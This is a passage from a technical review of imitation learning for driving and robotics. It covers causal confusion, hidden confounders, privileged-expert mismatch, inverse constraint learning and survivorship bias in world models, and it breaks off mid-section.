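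The choice of label matters mainly because each label suggests a different remedy. If the problem is covariate shift, designers can keep all the inputs and collect data from states where the cue and the true cause disagree. If the problem is a wrong cue, they can find it and hide it. Hiding a cue does less harm when the cue is useless, like the brake light, but a driver needs to know the car's speed. Both remedies require information that a careful expert's record does not contain.

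### Showing the imitator what matters

OREO, a method from 2021, needs only the demonstrations. It learns to assign each part of an image one of a fixed set of codes, so that parts of the same object tend to share a code. During training, it picks codes at random and hides every part that has them. A policy can't depend entirely on a cue that keeps disappearing, but OREO can't distinguish misleading objects from important ones. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' tests with the number on the screen, it scored 11.3% above cloning on average but did worse in 4 of the 15 games.

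Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead vary how each demonstration starts. At the first moment of a run, a pedestrian's position in the image depends on where the designer placed the pedestrian, but the brake light's state doesn't, because nobody has acted yet. Their method keeps a feature only if it depends on some part of the starting state that also affects the expert's next few actions. They prove that the method almost never hides a feature the expert uses, given unlimited demonstrations and several assumptions about the expert and the system.

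They tested the method on two simple simulated systems, a pole balanced on a cart and a two-jointed arm, each with a coloured marker that revealed the previous action. The results came close to those of covering the marker by hand, although a gap remained for the arm. The guarantee holds only if the starting states cover the whole possible range, which for a car would include driving at 50 km/h beside a parked bus. The method would also keep speed as an input, because a car's starting speed affects what the driver does next, so it wouldn't prevent the inertia problem.

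People usually look at what they are responding to, so Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded where the expert looked. Their method, GABRIL, makes a gaze map for each image by marking each gaze point as a blurred spot and adding fainter spots from the frames just before and after. Training then penalises the network if the parts of the image that activate it most strongly differ from this map. The policy doesn't need an eye tracker once it is trained.

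GABRIL scored 27.1% higher than cloning on average when the number was on the screen, and 13.0% higher when it wasn't. But in 11 of the 15 games, GABRIL with the number on the screen scored lower than plain cloning without it. Covering the number would have worked better in those games, although a designer has to identify the cue before covering it.

The researchers also tested GABRIL on ten simulated driving tasks, using 71 minutes of demonstrations. It improved on cloning by 8.2% on routes from the training data and by 8.5% under new combinations of weather and lighting. They trained only one model per method, so some of the improvement could be luck. They also discarded any drive with a collision, so the gaze data come only from drives that went well. An imitator would learn from a driver's gaze that the front edge of a parked bus matters, but not that somebody might step out from behind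 the bus.

Dai and colleagues ask the teacher which objects matter. In their method, CIVIL, the teacher sticks small markers on those objects and names them aloud while demonstrating. Software finds the objects and blacks out the rest of each image, and the policy learns from what remains. Another network then learns to extract the same features from complete images, so the robot can work without markers or speech.

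In a simulated task, the training demonstrations showed a red block on the left or right of a table, never in the middle. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked up a block in the middle, while the alternatives succeeded less than 20% of the time. Part of this advantage may come from extra images of the block in random positions, which were labeled with its location but included no actions.

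Dai and colleagues also asked ten people, eight of whom had interacted with robots before, to teach a real robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. In five minutes, they gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations or about 9 with markers and speech. The researchers then trained a policy on seven minutes of each kind. CIVIL's policy succeeded in over 77% of 27 test runs, against about 40% for cloning. The method depends on the teacher knowing what matters and being able to point to it, so a driver could mark the bus but not a pedestrian who isn't there.

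| Remedy | What it needs besides demonstrations | Main tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OREO | Nothing | 15 Atari games with a misleading number | 11.3% above cloning on average |
| Varied starting states | Control of the starting state; separable features | Two simple simulated systems | Close to hiding the cue by hand on one, with a gap on the other |
| GABRIL | An eye tracker | The same 15 games; ten simulated driving tasks | 27.1% above cloning in the games, about 8% in driving |
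| CIVIL | A teacher who marks and names the important objects | Simulated and real robot arms | Over 77% success against about 40% in the user study |

There is little evidence that these remedies work outside their original setting. When Wen and colleagues tried de Haan and colleagues' method on their own tasks, it scored below plain cloning with the same two snapshots on all four tasks where it could run. Wen and colleagues' own method did not significantly improve results when the imitator worked from images. According to Guo and colleagues, no fix for one form of causal confusion has been shown to transfer to another, except the laborious one of asking the expert for labels, as DAgger does.

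CIVIL worked in simulation and on a real robot arm, but all the tasks were on tabletops, with nearby objects as the misleading cues. GABRIL has been the most widely tested, and it helped in both Atari games and simulated driving. But the driving tests needed new gaze recordings and a gaze penalty weight 100,000 times smaller than in the games. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say they did not design GABRIL for the copycat problem, where the misleading information lies in the sequence of images and not in one part of the screen.

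## Reasons the expert saw but the record lacks

When the bus driver notices feet under a parked bus and slows from 20 km/h to 10, the camera doesn't record the feet. Choosing different cues from the recording could help an imitator that was misled by a brake light, because the true cause is also in its inputs, but it can't help here.

The feet are an unrecorded confounder, a factor that influences both the driver's action and its outcome. A doctor's unrecorded impression of a patient can play the same role in clinical data.

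### A coin the imitator cannot see

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) reduces the problem to a single hidden factor with two values. One car follows another. Let U be 1 if the car in front is slowing down and 0 if it isn't, with equal probability. The driver behind can tell from the tail light, and accelerates (X = 1) when U is 0 but not (X = 0) when U is 1. The outcome is good whenever X and U differ, so the driver always succeeds.

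The log comes from a drone that doesn't capture the tail light. All it shows is that the driver accelerates half the time. If an imitator accelerates with probability p, its chance of success is

$$p\cdot P(U=0)+(1-p)\cdot P(U=1)=\tfrac{1}{2}p+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)=\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Copying the driver's frequency gives p = ½, which succeeds half the time, as does every other value of p. More data won't help, because the log looks just like that of a driver who tosses a coin.

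Now suppose the car in front slows down only 10% of the time. An imitator that just matches how often the driver accelerates will accelerate 90% of the time and succeed in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. One that always accelerates succeeds in 90% of cases, but it fails every time the car in front slows down.

With a continuous action and a squared loss, the imitator learns an average. If the driver sees feet on 1 pass in 100, the best prediction for a bus is 19.9 km/h, which adds almost no caution. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) calls teachers "inimitable" when their extra information leaves the student with only an average to learn.

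### When copying can work

In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) worked out when an imitator can match an expert's results without knowing what the expert was trying to achieve. They start from a causal diagram, in which arrows show what influences what. If the imitator sees everything the expert's action depended on, ordinary cloning works, given enough data.

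Otherwise, the imitator needs a set of recorded factors, all known before it acts, that explains every connection between the expert's action and the outcome except the effect of the action itself. If such a set exists, the imitator should take each action as often as the expert did under the same combination of those factors. If none exists, the diagram alone can't guarantee that any policy learned from the log will match the expert.

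Some hidden reasons are therefore harmless. If the driver sometimes slows down to look at a shop window, the window affects the driver's speed but not whether someone is behind the bus. An imitator that slows equally often at random will do just as well on average. The feet are different because they also affect what happens if the car doesn't slow.

An imitator can also match an expert without having all the same senses. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to car horns, recorded by cameras without a microphone. In this example, the cars in front, behind and to the side determine whether a horn sounds. An imitator with cameras facing all three ways can work out when the driver would have heard a horn and match the driver perfectly. Without the side camera, it succeeds half the time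 whatever it does.

They also extend the condition to runs with several decisions. The imitator may get an early decision wrong because it lacks the expert's information, so each decision has to be checked on the assumption that the imitator will make the later ones too. A later action can sometimes make the early mistake harmless, but not always.

Extra inputs can make an imitator worse. In a simulated highway example from Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, the weather affects the outcome but not the driver's choice of speed. A car in the left lane brakes in response to both the weather and the tail light of the car in front. An imitator that used only the front car's speed reproduced the driver's outcomes almost exactly, with a difference of 0.0018, where 0 is a perfect match. An imitator that also used the left car's braking had a difference of 0.2937. Because it reacted to that car, its speed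 varied with the weather, while the driver's did not.

Even when the condition fails, the frequencies in a particular log sometimes make imitation possible. Suppose the action and the hidden factor affect the outcome only through the gap to the car in front. If the log records the gap, the imitator can look for a policy that produces each size of gap as often as the driver did. But the imitator must be able to learn from the log how different actions would change the gap, and a careful driver who keeps nearly the same gap all day provides little evidence of that.

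All these results depend on a correct diagram. We can't confirm from the log that the diagram is complete, so someone has to know, or guess, what the expert was responding to.

### Experts that never need to search

Researchers often create this problem themselves by training a teacher program with full access to a simulator's internal data, then training a student to copy it using only a camera or other limited sensors.

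Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, tested this on four simulated tasks. In one, called Corners, the player starts in the middle of a 9-by-9 grid and has to reach a randomly chosen corner. The teacher sees which corner it is and goes straight there. The student can't see this, so it should try the corners in turn, but the teacher's record contains no examples of searching.

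The teacher succeeded every time, but a cloned student succeeded 24% of the time, about the rate expected from picking one corner and stopping there. DAgger raised this only to 38%, because its corrections came from the same teacher, which still had access to the answer. A student that learned by trial and error from its own observations reached 100%, so the task could be solved without the teacher's information.

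The researchers then gave the students the teacher's observations. Every method that had failed now matched the teacher or came close, which is good evidence that missing information had caused the failures.

Their remedy restricts the teacher while it learns. Two networks compress the teacher's and the student's observations into summaries. Training makes the two summaries of the same moment alike and keeps summaries of different moments distinct, so information that only the teacher has tends to drop out. The teacher must choose its actions from its summary alone, and the student later uses the same policy with its own summary.

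In Corners, both then succeeded every time. When the researchers let the teacher's rewards reshape the summaries, private information leaked back in and the student's success rate fell to 28%.

### Restricting a simulated driver

An expert that can see through a bus doesn't need to slow down as a precaution. It can pass at full speed when nobody is behind the bus and brake when somebody is, but a student with an ordinary camera sees the same bus in both cases.

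Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, studied this kind of mismatch in the driving simulator CARLA. Their starting point was PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert that knows the exact position and motion of every road user. They changed its behaviour in several ways:

- It ignored road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view, with allowances for weather and darkness.
- It drove no faster than nearby traffic, even where the speed limit was higher, because the student often couldn't see the limit.
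- It braked for visible hazards nearby, even if its exact calculations predicted no collision.
- It slowed down at night and in heavy rain.
- It left more room for oncoming vehicles at unprotected turns.

They collected the same amount of data as before, with the same coverage of the simulated roads, and trained the same student network on it. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty that grows with each infraction, on a scale from 0 to 100:

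| Benchmark | Driver | Original expert | Restricted expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest6 v2 (36 routes of about 2 km) | Expert | 73 | 73 |
| Longest6 v2 | Student | 22.51 | 34.05 |
| Bench2Drive (routes of about 150 m) | Expert | 97.0 | 96.8 |
| Bench2Drive | Student | 83.56 | 84.94 |

The student's score rose by half on the long routes and slightly on the short ones, while the expert's score barely changed. The student had more room to improve on the long routes, where infractions have more time to accumulate. On Longest6 v2, the expert's average route completion fell from 100% to 93%, but its score stayed stable, presumably because it committed fewer or milder infractions.

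The new expert had a restricted view and also drove more cautiously, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. A student might benefit from a slower expert with wider safety margins, regardless of what that expert could see.

Nguyen and colleagues then improved the student. They removed a small component that made it steer too strongly towards the next point on its route, and gave it three route points instead of one. These changes raised its scores to 42.13 and 89.29. With more data, more sensors and a different image network, the best version reached 62 and 95.2. Only the gains in the table measure the benefit of changing the expert.

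### A better performer can be a worse teacher

In LEAD, two experts with nearly equal scores differed greatly as teachers. *Racing the Clock* (Meher, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the better performer was the worse teacher. A simulated robot had to find as many objects of a given kind, such as chairs, as it could in a limited number of steps. One expert knew where every object was. Another had to search, using what it had seen so far and what similar rooms in other buildings usually contained. A third explored unvisited areas without considering where the objects were likely to be.

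The researchers trained a student on each expert's demonstrations, using the same type of network, and tested it in ten new buildings. The table shows the share of reachable objects found:

| Expert | Expert, 400 steps | Its student, 400 steps | Expert, 2,000 steps | Its student, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows every location | 99.8% | 45.0% | 100.0% | 65.5% |
| Searches likely rooms | 91.6% | 58.0% | 98.0% | 72.7% |
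| Explores without such expectations | 52.1% | 44.5% | 93.8% | 68.5% |

The expert that knew everything never had to decide whether an unexplored room was worth a visit, so its student had no examples of that decision to copy. This explanation is plausible, but the first two experts also planned differently, one from object to object and the other from room to room, so Meher and colleagues don't attribute the whole difference to information. Each student's result has a margin of error of about 7 points, which makes the ranking at 2,000 steps less certain than the second expert's lead at 400.

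These results suggest that designers should choose an expert by testing its students, because an expert can score well by using information that its students will never have.

### When the expert is a person

Nobody can delete a pedestrian from a human driver's view, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work with people. People who control robots remotely may normally stand nearby and see things the robot can't, but they can work from the robot's cameras instead.

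*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) reports a test of this on a task where the robot had to choose which arm to use. When the operators could see cues that the cameras missed, the trained policy chose the correct arm 50% of the time, no better than chance. When the operators had to search for those cues through the robot's cameras, the policy chose correctly every time. These demonstrations included both the search and the evidence the operators used to choose.

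*Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with teams of small robots that cleared boxes from a floor. Every policy tested did substantially better when the operator had worked only from the robot's live camera feed, although each score was an average of just three runs.

A driver on a public road needs a full view, so the record has to come closer to what the driver sees and hears. A low camera could show feet under a bus, and a microphone could pick up horns. This works only for reasons the designer has thought of.

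Earlier frames may also contain the missing cause. If someone walked behind the bus three seconds ago, a policy with a memory can still respond to them. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the history of a run to infer factors that the expert saw but that are missing from the log. This works only if the history contains some trace of the factor, and using the history brings back the risk that the imitator will copy its own previous actions.

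Another option is to control how people explain the recorded actions. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a project on driving models that reason in words, labels each driving decision only with causes that appear in the recording up to that moment. This avoids teaching the model to cite things it couldn't have seen. But it can't supply causes the cameras missed, so if only the driver saw the feet he slowed for, the labeller still wouldn't know the real reason.

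If a person stays in the car, their intentions can reveal what the sensors miss. A supervisor whose foot moves towards the brake has probably seen something. In the coin example, the driver's intended action reveals U exactly, so a program that follows it succeeds every time. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the best policy that uses a person's intended action does at least as well as the best policy that ignores it. Sometimes the best response is to do the opposite of what the person intends, because the hidden factor leads them to choose badly.

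Their algorithms learn which intentions to follow by interrupting people before they act and trying different actions, some at random. That is reasonable in a simulator or a game, but on a road it would sometimes mean overruling a driver who was about to brake for a child.

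## Inferring forbidden states from safe behaviour

Even if a log contains everything the driver saw, it doesn't show whether a missing manoeuvre was dangerous, like passing a parked bus at full speed, or useless, like flashing the headlights at an empty one. Inverse constraint learning tries to tell the two apart by also using the driver's goal. If the driver wanted to finish the route quickly, passing at full speed would have helped, so the driver's decision to slow down on all 10,000 occasions suggests that something ruled out passing at full speed. Flashing the headlights wouldn't have helped, so the fact that the driver never did it doesn't suggest that it was forbidden.

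*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with two bridges. A lion sits on the bridge along the shorter route, but the imitator trains in a simulator without the lion. The imitator can still learn to avoid that bridge, because the expert took the longer route and nothing in the simulator accounts for that choice.

### Two routes

Scobee and Sastry, in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express this reasoning as probabilities. Suppose someone can walk to a shop by a route of length 4 or a route of length 8, and prefers shorter walks. The model makes the probability of each route proportional to exp(−length), so the chance of taking the long one is

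$$\frac{e^{-8}}{e^{-4}+e^{-8}}\approx 0.018$$

If the short route is open, the probability that the walker takes the long route five times out of five is 0.018⁵, or about 2 in a billion. If the short route is closed, the probability is 1, so the same choices are about 500 million times more likely.

The walks give no evidence about a place on neither route, because closing it would leave both probabilities unchanged. They give very little evidence about a place on a much worse route. Suppose there is a third route of length 12, and the short one is closed. The walker would then have a 91% chance of taking the route of length 8 on all five walks, and closing the third route as well would only raise that chance to 100%.

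In general, let R(ξ) be the total reward of a run ξ, and let C be a set of forbidden states and actions. The model is

$$P(\xi \mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}$$

for runs that avoid C, and zero for all others. Z(C) adds up the numerator over the permitted runs, and β measures how strongly the expert prefers better runs (it was 1 in the example). The C that best explains the record is the one that removes as much probability as possible without ruling out any demonstrated run.

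Taken literally, this rule forbids everything that isn't in the record. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time, starting with the one that explains most and stopping when the next would explain too little. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another approach, which subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of C.

Scobee and Sastry tested their method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They first estimated people's preferences from walks across the empty floor, then looked for constraints that would explain the detours. The method found the obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three free squares as forbidden.

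On a simulated grid, the method failed to infer a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so hardly anyone would have moved that way even without the ban. Missing the ban does no harm until someone gives the imitator a goal in the upper left.

### Several tasks, one constraint

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) looks for constraints that hold across many tasks, such as keeping away from the scene of an accident wherever the car is going. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a game between a policy for each task and one shared constraint. Training adjusts the policies to earn more reward and adjusts the constraint to penalise them for doing things that the experts didn't do.

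Let r_k be the reward for task k, let c be the charge for each state and action, and let J(π, f) be the expected total of f over a run of policy π. The game alternates between two steps:

$$\pi_k=\arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi,r_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,c)\le\delta$$

$$c=\arg\max_{c}\sum_{k}\big[J(\pi_k,c)-J(\pi_k^{E},c)\big]$$

For each task, the first step trains the best policy whose total penalty stays within a small allowance δ. The second step searches a limited family of penalty functions for the one that penalises these policies, and those from earlier rounds, most heavily relative to the experts' policies π_k^E.

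In the bus example, the first policy has no constraint and passes buses at 50 km/h. The driver never does this, so the second step penalises it. The next policy might save time by running red lights, which the driver also never does, so the second step adds that to the constraint too.

If the demonstrations cover only one task, the inferred constraint can forbid everything the expert had no reason to do. A driver who always follows the same route never enters the side streets, so the method may forbid those streets. Records of other trips would show the driver using them, but would still contain no full-speed passes.

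Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but doing so broke the hidden constraint. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and combining them didn't work either. When the researchers trained one constraint on all ten tasks together, it roughly matched the real walls.

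With enough rounds, their method is guaranteed to find a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and breaks the true constraint hardly more often, but it is not guaranteed to recover the exact constraint. Guaranteeing that would take as many sufficiently different, optimal experts as there are pairs of state and action, which is 648 for Scobee and Sastry's grid of 81 squares and eight moves.

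### Harm, or the point of no return

An expert might be trying to avoid only the failure set (here, collisions) or the whole unsafe set, which also includes every state from which a collision can no longer be prevented. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that safe demonstrations can't distinguish the two sets. Control engineers call the unsafe set a "backward reachable tube".

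Suppose one driver's only safety rule is to avoid collisions, while another avoids every state from which a collision is inevitable. The first driver must also stay out of those states, because entering one would lead to a collision. The second never collides, because those states include collisions themselves. If the drivers otherwise want the same things, the same driving is best for both, and we cannot tell from their logs which rule either was following.

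Qadri and colleagues also prove that, under ideal conditions, the first round of the game already recovers the unsafe set. There is no constraint yet, and the training keeps the policy partly random, so the policy reaches every state. A classifier trained to separate its states from the expert's then gives each state the score

$$\hat c(s)=\ln\frac{\rho_{\text{policy}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

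where ρ is how often each of them visits s. The score is infinite wherever the expert never goes. If the expert sometimes visits every state from which it can still stay safe, those unvisited states are exactly the unsafe set.

A careful expert doesn't visit every safe state. The bus driver keeps a safety margin and avoids many states that are merely uncomfortable, so a constraint inferred from what the driver avoids would forbid some safe states too. Combining demonstrations from many tasks reduces this problem, but only if the expert has some reason to enter the margin.

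The unsafe set also depends on the machine. A vehicle travelling at speed v and braking at rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres, and a loaded truck that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50. If a wall blocks the road, the failure set is the same for both vehicles: hitting the wall. But from skilled drivers' records, the car's imitator would learn never to travel at 20 m/s within 25 metres of the wall, and the truck's imitator would learn never to do so within 50 metres.

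For the expert's own machine, the inferred constraint is more useful than the failure set because it shows the last moment to act. But it causes problems when designers apply it to another machine. With the truck's constraint, the car would start slowing 50 metres away when 25 would be enough, and in a tight space it might have no permitted way to reach its goal.

The car's constraint can be safe for the truck, depending on how the truck uses it. A planner that knows the truck's brakes and looks far enough ahead will start braking at 50 metres, because if it braked any later, the truck would eventually enter the forbidden region. But a simple safety check that brakes only at the edge of that region would start braking at 25 metres, and the truck would hit the wall at about 14 m/s (51 km/h).

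Qadri and colleagues assume that a clumsier machine has a larger unsafe set than a moderately agile one. Under that assumption, a constraint from the moderately agile machine would not make the clumsier one too cautious, although they argue that it would. Any state outside the larger unsafe set is also outside the smaller one, so the borrowed constraint forbids no state that is safe for the clumsier machine.

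Their experiments used a simulated car that had to steer around a circular obstacle. One version could change its speed and direction about twice as sharply as the other. They ran the method of Kim and colleagues on about 200 tasks for each version and compared the results with unsafe sets they had calculated directly. The learned regions resembled the calculated ones, and the less agile car's region was larger. They attribute the remaining errors to places the demonstrations didn't cover well. They analysed transfer between machines only theoretically.

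Anwar and colleagues did test transfer. They learned a constraint on where a simulated four-legged robot could go, then applied it to a simpler robot and to a version of the first robot with two legs disabled, and both performed about as well as an expert. This is compatible with Qadri and colleagues' result, because a machine that can stop almost at once has an unsafe set barely larger than its failure set. For the simpler robot, Anwar and colleagues also learned the constraint from position alone, so it couldn't include a stopping distance.

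Qadri and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, learning a constraint for each of several machines and keeping only the states forbidden for all of them. For the car and the truck, that would leave the car's 25 metres. The most agile machine limits how close the result can get to the true failure set.

### Caution outside the record

Three methods from 2026 are meant to keep an imitator safe in states the expert never visited. They differ in how they determine which of those states to avoid.

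Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, look for small changes to the demonstrations that would have increased the reward. They train a model on the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action. They then take short stretches of a demonstration, randomly change the actions and use the model to predict the results. If a changed stretch has a higher reward than the original, including an estimate of the reward that would follow, the method marks it as forbidden.

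If the expert's run is the best one possible within the constraints, any change that does better must break a constraint somewhere. Otherwise, someone could follow the changed stretch, continue in the best permitted way and beat the expert, which contradicts the assumption.

One advantage is that the model doesn't have to predict the harm. A model trained on examples of safely passing a bus may be unable to predict a collision, but the method only needs it to predict that passing at 25 km/h takes less time than passing at 20. However, the method would also forbid 25 km/h if the driver had slowed only to give the passengers a smooth ride.

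Zhang and colleagues compared their method with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from runs by weaker policies, some of which may break the constraints. In four simulated mazes, the average overlap between the learned and true forbidden areas was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, against 0.43 for ICSDICE. A planner then used each learned map to steer towards a goal. The table shows how much of the time it was in a forbidden area:

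| Maze | True map | ICSDICE | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% | 17.4% | 4.2% |
| Wide | 3.2% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| Disk | 0.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Zigzag | 6.0% | 20.9% | 9.3% |

The planner sometimes violated the constraint even with the true map, so errors in the learned constraint don't explain all the remaining violations. On five harder tasks with simulated robots, the method reduced violations by 35–97% compared with ICSDICE. In the best case, a four-legged robot's violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 steps, while its reward fell by about 10%.

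*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, a form of Q-learning that doesn't try to recover a constraint. Q-learning estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. A second network estimates the probability φ(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations.

SafeQIL uses φ in two ways. In unfamiliar states, it replaces the task reward with a penalty of ln φ(s), which is about −0.1 when φ is 0.9 and −4.6 when φ is 0.01. It also lowers Q when Q exceeds an estimate taken from a matching demonstrated state. A shortcut through unfamiliar states should then rarely look better than what the expert did. If the policy does stray, the penalties favour returning to familiar states.

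They recorded 40 demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, with people steering by keyboard. They compared SafeQIL with VICRL, which infers constraints and allows for uncertainty about them, and with SAC, which simply maximises reward. Each cell shows reward, then safety cost:

| Task | People | SAC | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 |
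| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 |
| Push an object | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 |

SafeQIL had lower costs than SAC on all four tasks, but it earned negative reward on two of them, while the people completed every task without violations. VICRL had lower costs than SafeQIL on three tasks, but earned much less reward on two of those. The evidence for the limit on Q is also mixed. Without the limit, the average cost on the first task fell from 34 to 29, but costs varied much more between the three training runs.

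Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, learn a barrier function h(s), which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In its simplest form, the rule for moving from state s to state s′ is

$$h(s')\ge(1-\alpha)\,h(s)$$

If α is 0.1, h can fall by at most 10% per step, from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81, so the robot approaches the boundary more and more slowly and never crosses it. If the robot is already on the wrong side, h must rise.

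The training treats the expert's states as safe and the learner's own states as unsafe, even when nothing has gone wrong. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the robot avoid safe behaviour that the demonstrations do not include. The learner also practises in a simulator, where it can collide with obstacles that the expert never met.

With the barrier added, three existing imitation methods had no collisions in tests where a simulated car faced a wall that was absent during training. Without the barrier, the collision rate was 20.5% for GAIL, 12.3% for MPAIL and zero for AIRL, so the barrier made no difference to AIRL's safety in this test.

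On a real robot, they ran 20 trials of each version:

| Method | Collisions without barrier | Collisions with barrier | Goals reached without barrier | Goals reached with barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| MPAIL | 6 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

GAIL with a barrier avoided every obstacle but almost never reached its destination. The MPAIL result is more impressive, although zero collisions in 20 trials is compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence.

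### What the methods assume about the expert

All these methods assume that the expert's behaviour is a good guide to what is allowed, but they need different amounts of information about the goal:

| Method | What it needs to know about the goal | What it assumes about the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Scobee and Sastry | The reward, or an estimate from unconstrained behaviour | Prefers better runs exponentially; never breaks the constraint |
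| Kim and colleagues | The reward for each task | Is a suitable standard of safety, but may earn less than the best possible reward |
| Zhang and colleagues | The reward, as a smooth function | Is nearly optimal within the constraints |
| Papadopoulos and Vouros | The reward received at each step | Behaves safely and earns enough reward to be worth following |
| Vishwakarma and colleagues | Nothing beyond the demonstrations | Behaves safely and shows most of the useful ways to act |

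When a method relies on a known goal, an error in the goal can look like a constraint. If the designer assumes the bus driver wants to save time, but the driver is paid by the hour and enjoys a slow ride, the method will infer a ban that doesn't exist. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. A driver who strongly dislikes speeding past buses may leave the same log as one who would never do it, though the two might behave differently with a dying passenger on board.

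The strength of the evidence also depends on how rational the expert is. With β = 1, the probability of five long walks was about 2 in a billion. With β = 0.1, the walker barely cares about distance, and the probability rises to 1%. The calculation also assumes the walker made a separate decision each time. If the walker chose once and then followed a habit, the probability is 1.8% even with β = 1.

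Zhang and colleagues' experiments may include an example of this problem. In tests where they already knew the form of the constraint, they had to find only one number, whose true value was −3 for both robots. They estimated −2.98 from a single demonstration by a running robot, but −2.05 from one by a four-legged robot. The four-legged robot's demonstration also fitted their mathematical conditions for optimal behaviour less well.

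Mistakes in the demonstrations cause a different error in Scobee and Sastry's method. It rules out any constraint that a demonstration breaks, so one careless full-speed pass among 10,000 slow ones would make it reject the correct constraint. Kim and colleagues' method tolerates some imperfection. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the method no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the policy it learned still earned more reward than the expert and was just as safe.

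It is easier to justify assumptions about the expert when the expert is a machine, because nobody has described how a bus driver decides to slow down as precisely as a robot's safety filter can be described. In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) consider robots that each pass their actions through such a filter. The robots watch each other move and use the filter's structure to infer each other's constraints.

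A method can correctly infer a ban without learning the reason for it. If it describes states by speed and distance from a bus, it can learn to forbid passing a bus closely at high speed, but it won't learn whether the same limit applies beside a tall hedge. It also doesn't learn how bad a violation would be, because it classes both mounting a kerb and hitting a child as forbidden. To estimate the harm, an imitator needs a way to predict what would happen after a violation, or records of cases where something went wrong.

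## Predicting harm from records that ended safely, and adding failures

Deleting accidents from a log makes a dangerous action look safe, as it did for the reckless driver passing parked buses. Suppose drivers also attempt 1,000 risky overtakes, 5% of them end in a collision, and whoever compiles the log drops those 50 runs. The log then contains 950 successes and no collisions, and a planner that predicts outcomes from it will overtake whenever that saves time.

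Dropping only some of the collisions also distorts the risk. If the true risk is p and the compiler drops a share k of the bad runs, the risk in the log is

$$\frac{p\,(1-k)}{1-kp}$$

With p at 5% and k at 90%, the log shows 5 collisions in 955 overtakes, or about 0.5%.

The distortion is worst in the last moments before the harm. Suppose that in 60 of the 1,000 overtakes, the oncoming car gets within 10 metres while the driver is still in its lane. Fifty of these end in a collision, and in the other ten somebody swerves in time. In the full log, 83% of such moments lead to a collision. The filtered log keeps only the ten swerves, so a world model trained on it learns that somebody always swerves in time.

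### Half a second before impact

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tested whether existing driving models make this mistake. The researchers took 100 dashcam videos in which the car carrying the camera was about to collide with something. They gave each model a single frame and the camera car's path, but no information about how anyone else would move, and had it generate about four seconds of video. Reviewers who didn't know which model had made each video then judged whether it contained a collision.

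Two of the models, Vista and GEM, came from earlier projects. The researchers trained the third, which they call the neutral world model, on routine driving and on real accident videos from the MM-AU dataset. Crash clips made up 41% of its training samples. The researchers also gave extra weight to errors in parts of the image containing other road users, because a pedestrian covers so few pixels that mistakes there would otherwise barely affect the loss.

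When the prediction started 0.5 seconds before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9% of the scenes, GEM in 12% and the neutral model in 86%. Vista and GEM also missed most collisions when the prediction started 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds before impact, but those results are weaker evidence because more could still change.

The researchers sorted the missed collisions by how the generated video avoided them:

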